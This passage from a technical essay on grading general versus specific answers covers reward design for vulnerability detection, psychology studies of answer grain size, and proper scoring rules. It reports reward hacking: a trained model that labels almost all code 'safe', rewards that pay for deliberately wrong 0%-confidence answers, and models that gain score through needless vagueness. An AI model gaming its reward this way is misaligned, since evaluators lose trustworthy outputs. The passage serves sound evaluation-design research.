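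Because the parent earns as much as the exact answer, the retreat threshold is 1. A model that is 99% sure of "use after free" still gains slightly by naming the parent, which also covers "double free". The rule prevents a retreat of two levels or more, but it gives no reason to choose the exact answer over its parent. The model may also list several weaknesses and needs only one match, so it can raise its score by adding guesses.

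Li, Yu and Wang trained Qwen3-4B with this reward on C and C++ code in which each flawed function was paired with its repaired version. Performance dropped sharply during training. The model learned to call nearly all the code safe, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of naming the right weakness. Half the functions were repaired versions, so calling everything safe was right half the time.

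This drift toward "safe" differs from specificity collapse because "safe" is a false answer for flawed code, while "expired pointer dereference" would be a true but general one. Li, Yu and Wang did not measure how often the model named the parent instead of the exact weakness, so we can't tell from the run whether full credit for parents made the labels more general.

They also checked how well label matching measures a model's understanding. Of 400 sampled answers by Qwen3-4B, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable. Only 16 of these named a weakness that passed the parent-or-child rule, and nine of those 16 gave a cause unrelated to the actual flaw. Of the other 122, eight identified the right cause despite the non-matching label.

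Rewards that checked the explanation worked better. In one, a language model compared the stated cause with the vulnerability report and the repair. Another used a separate checklist for each function. Naming the right type of weakness earned 0.4, pointing to the faulty code earned up to 0.2, and explaining the cause earned up to 0.4. A wrong type earned −0.4. Accepting a slightly general name matters less under the checklist, because the model still has to find the faulty line and explain what goes wrong there to earn the remaining 0.6.

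## Scoring rules that do not pay for needless vagueness

Half credit for a general answer, as in the cell-typing scores, is a convention. The amount would be better justified if it depended on how the person asking will use the answer. "Some kind of cancer" may be enough for a family doctor to refer a patient, but it doesn't help a specialist choose between two drugs.

### What a general answer is worth to the person asking

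One way to value an answer is to calculate how much it improves a decision. Suppose that 60% of patients with a suspicious scan have a harmless growth, 20% have cancer A and 20% have cancer B. A family doctor must decide whom to refer. Catching a cancer adds 10 points, and each referral subtracts 2. Without further information, the best policy is to refer everyone, which averages 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 points per patient. If a reliable system identifies the patients with cancer, the doctor can refer only them, and the average rises to 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2. Knowing the type of cancer would not raise it further, because the doctor would refer the same patients.

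A specialist already knows that the patient has one of the two cancers. The right drug earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 3, so choosing between them at random averages 3.5. The answer "cancer" leaves that average unchanged, while naming the exact type raises it to 10.

A third doctor must decide whether to treat and which drug to use, and treating a patient who has no cancer also loses 3 points. In the table, the credit is the gain from the general answer divided by the gain from the exact one.

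| Decision | No answer | General answer | Exact answer | Credit for the general answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to refer | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| Whether to treat, and with which drug | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| Which drug, when cancer is certain | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

These figures assume that the answers are always right. If the exact answer might be wrong, the general one can be useful even to the specialist. Suppose a further test identifies the cancer with certainty but subtracts 2 points. A specialist who hears only "cancer" orders the test and scores 8 points. One who hears "cancer A" and trusts it gives drug A and scores 13p − 3 points on average, where p is the probability that the system is right. Naming the type is therefore better only if p is above 11/13, or about 85%. Without the test, the threshold would be 50%, because the specialist would have to guess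 anyway.

Most test sets have no single kind of user, so their builders have to choose an intended use before they can set the credit this way.

### How people trade accuracy against detail

Psychologists have measured what people prefer when they can't have both accuracy and detail. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates. In one, people were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Only the wide estimate contains the correct number, but 90% preferred the narrow one, as Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*.

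The model adds two penalties. The first is the distance from the estimate's midpoint to the truth, divided by the estimate's width, which is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 16/250 = 0.06 for the wide one. The second rises with the logarithm of the width. The narrow estimate has the lower total only if the natural logarithm of the width has a weight of at least 0.42.

This preference for a near miss only weakly supports giving "Labrador" more credit than "dog", because the participants knew the truth and the narrow estimate could not mislead them. In *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, Isengildina and Mattos (2015) instead measured how much people would pay for forecasts of price ranges. The amount depended most on whether the range contained the price, then on the width of the range, and least on the relative size of the error.

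People also give narrow estimates themselves. In the 1997 paper, 44 students answered 42 questions as if a friend had asked them, choosing a scale for each answer, such as years, decades or centuries. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another group had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, but these were not significantly wider and contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median participant in that group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to indicate roughly how large their error may be, rather than to guarantee that the truth is inside.

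In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied how people choose between specific and general answers. In their first experiment, 40 students answered 40 questions about dates and quantities twice, once with an exact value or narrow range and once with a wide range. They then chose which of the two answers to give, as if they were expert witnesses before a government committee. The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and overall the answers they chose were right 59% of the time.

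The students' choices were sensible but far from perfect. The narrow answer was right 50% of the time when they chose it, and would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the wide one.

Another experiment paid students for their answers. A correct wide answer earned 1 shekel, and any wrong answer cost 1. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels on half the questions and 5 on the rest. The table shows average earnings, scaled to 40 questions.

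| Policy | Narrow answer pays 2 | Narrow answer pays 5 | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own choices | 9.2 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Always narrow | −10.9 | 17.9 | 3.5 |
| Always wide | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Random mixture | −1.0 | 13.8 | 6.4 |

Goldsmith and colleagues then fitted two models to the choices. In the first, a student gives the narrow answer if their confidence in it is above a fixed threshold. The best-fitting threshold was 74% when the narrow answer paid 2 shekels and 58% when it paid 5. This model predicted about 90% of the choices. In the second, a student compares the expected values of the two answers, as the retreat threshold does. That model predicted only 76% of the choices.

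To maximize their expected earnings, students should have given the narrow answer whenever it was at least 67% as likely to be right as the wide one, or at least 33% as likely when the payment for narrow answers was higher. Their choices best fitted thresholds of 80% and 69%, so they were more cautious than the payments justified, especially when detail paid well. This caution may have cost them less money because they were also overconfident. Their average confidence in their narrow answers was 35%, but only 24% were right.

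Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) later added a minimum level of detail to the model. When people knew little, no answer could be both specific enough to be useful and likely enough to be right. They often gave an answer they weren't confident in rather than one that was uselessly vague, but answering "don't know" let them avoid both. A scoring rule that sets a minimum level of detail should therefore also allow "don't know", or it will encourage guessing.

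### Three ways to charge for vagueness

A logarithmic score can treat a general answer as assigning equal probability to each of its leaves. In the dog-and-cat tree, "dog" gives each of the three breeds a probability of one third. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct leaf. If the picture shows a golden retriever, "golden retriever" scores 0, "retriever" −1, "dog" −1.58 and "animal" −2.32. The points lost equal the number of bits of information the answer leaves out.

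A wrong answer puts no probability on the correct leaf and scores minus infinity, so a model that is 99% sure of "dog" would still have to answer "animal". The grader can prevent this by reserving some probability for the leaves outside the answer. With a reserve of 10%, the expected scores are −3.36 for "golden retriever", −2.47 for "retriever", −2.25 for "dog" and −2.32 for "animal", so "dog" is best. With a reserve of 40%, "retriever" is best. By choosing the reserve, the grader in effect chooses a confidence level for the model.

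Like information content, the score depends on how many leaves the hierarchy lists. If the model can report its five leaf probabilities directly, its expected score is −2.11, which is better than that of any single label under either reserve.

Dates and quantities have a natural distance, which allows a milder penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, describe an interval score for ranges that should contain the truth with a stated probability, such as 90%. The penalty is

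width + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside,

where α is the share of cases in which the range may miss. For a 90% range, α is 0.10 and the multiplier is 20. The range from the model's 5% point to its 95% point has the lowest expected penalty, so making it wider for safety doesn't help.

Most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred "140 to 150" in the United Nations example. At 90%, that estimate also scores better here, with a penalty of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250 for "50 to 300". At 95%, the multiplier doubles to 40 and the narrow estimate's penalty rises to 370, so the wide one scores better. The question therefore has to state the probability. The grader also has to rescale the penalties before averaging them, or an error of a million people will far outweigh an error of ten years. For dogs and cats, there is no obvious scale for measuring the distance.

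Utility-discounted accuracy works for labels that have no measure of distance between them. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) propose it in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, for classifiers that can answer with a set of labels. It starts by giving a credit of 1/k to an answer that lists k labels, including the true one. A model that can't choose between those labels could pick one at random and be right 1/k of the time, so the set gets the same credit as a random pick would get on average.

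An earlier version of the work, *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (2011), uses two physicians to show why this credit may be too low. One always lists every possible disease, and the other names one at random. Both score the same on average, but the first is open about knowing nothing. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore raise the credit for sets to reflect how much the user dislikes unpredictable results. For a set of two labels, they consider a credit between 0.6 and 0.8 reasonable.

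*Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2021) gives two common formulas for the higher credit. The table applies them to the golden retriever, counting "retriever" as a set of two labels, "dog" as three and "animal" as five.

| Credit if the truth is among k labels | Animal | Dog | Retriever | Golden retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
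| 1.6/k − 0.6/k² | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2.2/k − 1.2/k² | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Mortier and colleagues proved that if a correct set of k labels earns a credit of 1/k or less, a larger set never has a higher expected score than the most likely single label. The two higher credits both make the more general "retriever" the best answer, but under the last formula, even "animal" scores slightly better than "golden retriever".

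The higher credit can also reward a classifier for rarely choosing a single class. In one test by Zaffalon and colleagues, two classifiers sorted chess positions into two classes after seeing only five training examples. The cautious one chose a single class in 2% of cases and scored about 0.65, the credit for leaving both classes open. The ordinary one scored less, although it was right in 59% of the cases that the cautious one left open.

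Whether reliability deserves this bonus depends on how often the user relies on the system. Zaffalon and colleagues compare a patient who needs one diagnosis with a trader who makes many transactions a day. The trader can accept a loss on one transaction if the day's total is good. The advantage of the cautious answer disappears as the number of decisions grows.

### Asking for a specific answer and a probability

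A model can also express doubt without giving up detail by answering "golden retriever, 38%". The grader then needs a proper scoring rule, under which a model can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than its own. Gneiting and Raftery call such a rule strictly proper if reporting any other probability worsens the expected score.

A common example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. For a stated probability c, the score is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong.

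Used alone, this score can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest one. An honest "golden retriever, 38%" has an expected score of −0.24, but "teapot, 0%" scores a perfect 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that training on real question sets can produce such deliberate wrong answers when the reward allows them. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. An honest answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p², so the most likely answer always has the highest expected score. "Golden retriever" now has an expected score of 0.14, while "teapot" still scores 0.

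Tan and colleagues show that rewards like this are equivalent to averaging Kalai and colleagues' rule over all possible confidence targets, which set the penalty for wrong answers. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose one target.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent vagueness if the grader accepts any true label. "Dog, 80%" would have an expected score of 0.64, while "animal, 100%" would score 1. The rule rewards a model for stating its true confidence in its answer, but the model can still choose an easy answer. The grader therefore has to fix the level of detail and mark "dog" as wrong when the question asks for the breed.

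If the evaluator asks only for the breed, "golden retriever, 38%" doesn't tell the user whether the alternative is another retriever or a cat. The evaluator can instead ask for the most likely label at every level, each with its own probability, and score each level separately. In the example, the model would answer "dog, 80%", "retriever, 65%" and "golden retriever, 38%". Because it has to answer at every level, the model can't give a safe general answer in place of an uncertain specific one. If the labels were diagnoses, a doctor could use the general one for a referral and the specific one for a prescription. The evaluator still has to choose how much each level counts towards the total score.

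### Reporting a curve and stating the level

An evaluator who doesn't know what users need can report results for many levels of caution. Valmadre does this for classifiers by choosing the most informative label whose probability is above a threshold, then repeating this for every threshold. The resulting curve plots how often the answers are true against how much of the correct label's information they contain, which Valmadre calls information recall.

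Classifiers with the same score on one measure can differ widely on another, as a comparison on the 10,000 species shows. Two of the classifiers, Deep RTC and PS softmax, had the same trained weights and differed only in how they turned raw scores into probabilities. When they had to name a species, both had an F-score of 71.7. When 95% of the answers had to be true, PS softmax kept 49.1% of the information and Deep RTC kept only 17.6%. An ordinary classifier kept 45.9%, despite its slightly lower F-score of 69.9.

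A curve shows what a model can do at each level of caution, but not which level it uses by default. Marking the default on the curve helps distinguish detail the model has lost from detail it withholds. If training lowers the whole curve, the model has become worse at telling the labels apart or at judging its own confidence. If the curve stays the same but the default moves towards general answers, the model can still give the detail but does so less often.

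The evaluator needs a probability for each label to draw the curve. If the model writes free text, the evaluator can instead use how often its repeated answers agree, though a model that repeats the same mistake will then look confident.

When the intended use is known, it is simpler to state the level of detail in the question, as in "Which breed is this?", and to say whether a more general answer earns any credit. Ellinger and colleagues found that models often answer at the level of detail a question implies, even when they are unsure. Stating the level should therefore reduce needless vagueness, but it may increase guessing unless the question also says how the grader scores wrong answers and "I don't know".

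### Checks for an evaluator

Before testing any model, an evaluator can check a scoring rule by applying it to an imaginary system that gives the same general answer every time. The answers tried should include the root, each top-level class and any common label in between. A rule that gives half credit for any true ancestor fails this check, because in the dog-and-cat example "animal" scores better than the model's best guess at the breed. For written answers, the evaluator can try an uninformative reply, such as "an author" to a question about who wrote a book.

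This check detects a scoring rule under which a system can do well without looking at the picture, but it misses smaller incentives to be vague. A rule might give no credit for "animal" but still give a model that is 85% sure of the breed a higher expected score for answering "retriever" than for naming the breed.

During training, the evaluator can test the model at regular intervals on the same set of held-out questions and plot the share of answers at each level of the hierarchy. Wrong answers and refusals need their own lines, because an answer that confidently names the wrong breed would raise the average depth and look like an improvement. The plot shows when answers become more general, but not whether the change is justified.

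*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* tests whether training makes a model more general mainly when it is unsure. It measures confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original model's answer, then compares the odds of a more general answer after training at low and high confidence. Suppose training made 40% of low-confidence answers more general but only 10% of high-confidence ones. The odds are 40 to 60 and 10 to 90, so the ratio is 6. If both shares were 40%, the ratio would be 1, a sign that the model had become vaguer regardless of what it knew. Even when the ratio is high, the 10% of confident answers that lost detail may be needlessly vague. The comparison also relies on the original model's confidence being a good guide to whether it was right.

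A more direct check is to ask again for the specific label. Suppose a model answers "dog" for 100 photographs, split about equally among three breeds, and then has to name the breed in each. If it gets 90 right, it could have given the breed the first time. If it gets 35 right, that is little better than chance, and "dog" was a sensible answer. For results in between, the evaluator can compare the share of correct breeds with the confidence the intended use requires.

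The second question can't recover detail that training has erased, so the evaluator should also ask it of a copy of the model saved before training. If the older copy names 90 breeds correctly and the new one names 35, the model has lost the ability to distinguish many of them. A model may also refuse or repeat "dog" out of habit, which makes it look less knowledgeable than it is.

The last check compares the model's usual answer with the best of several attempts. SpeciaRL uses the same comparison to set its moving bar. This can reveal specific knowledge that the model expresses only some of the time, but, like the best-of-64 results, it also counts lucky guesses. The evaluator can reduce the effect of lucky guesses by taking the most common specific label among the attempts, without looking at the reference answer, and checking how often that label is right. If the model answers "dog" every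 time, neither version can show whether it knows the breed, so the evaluator has to ask for it.
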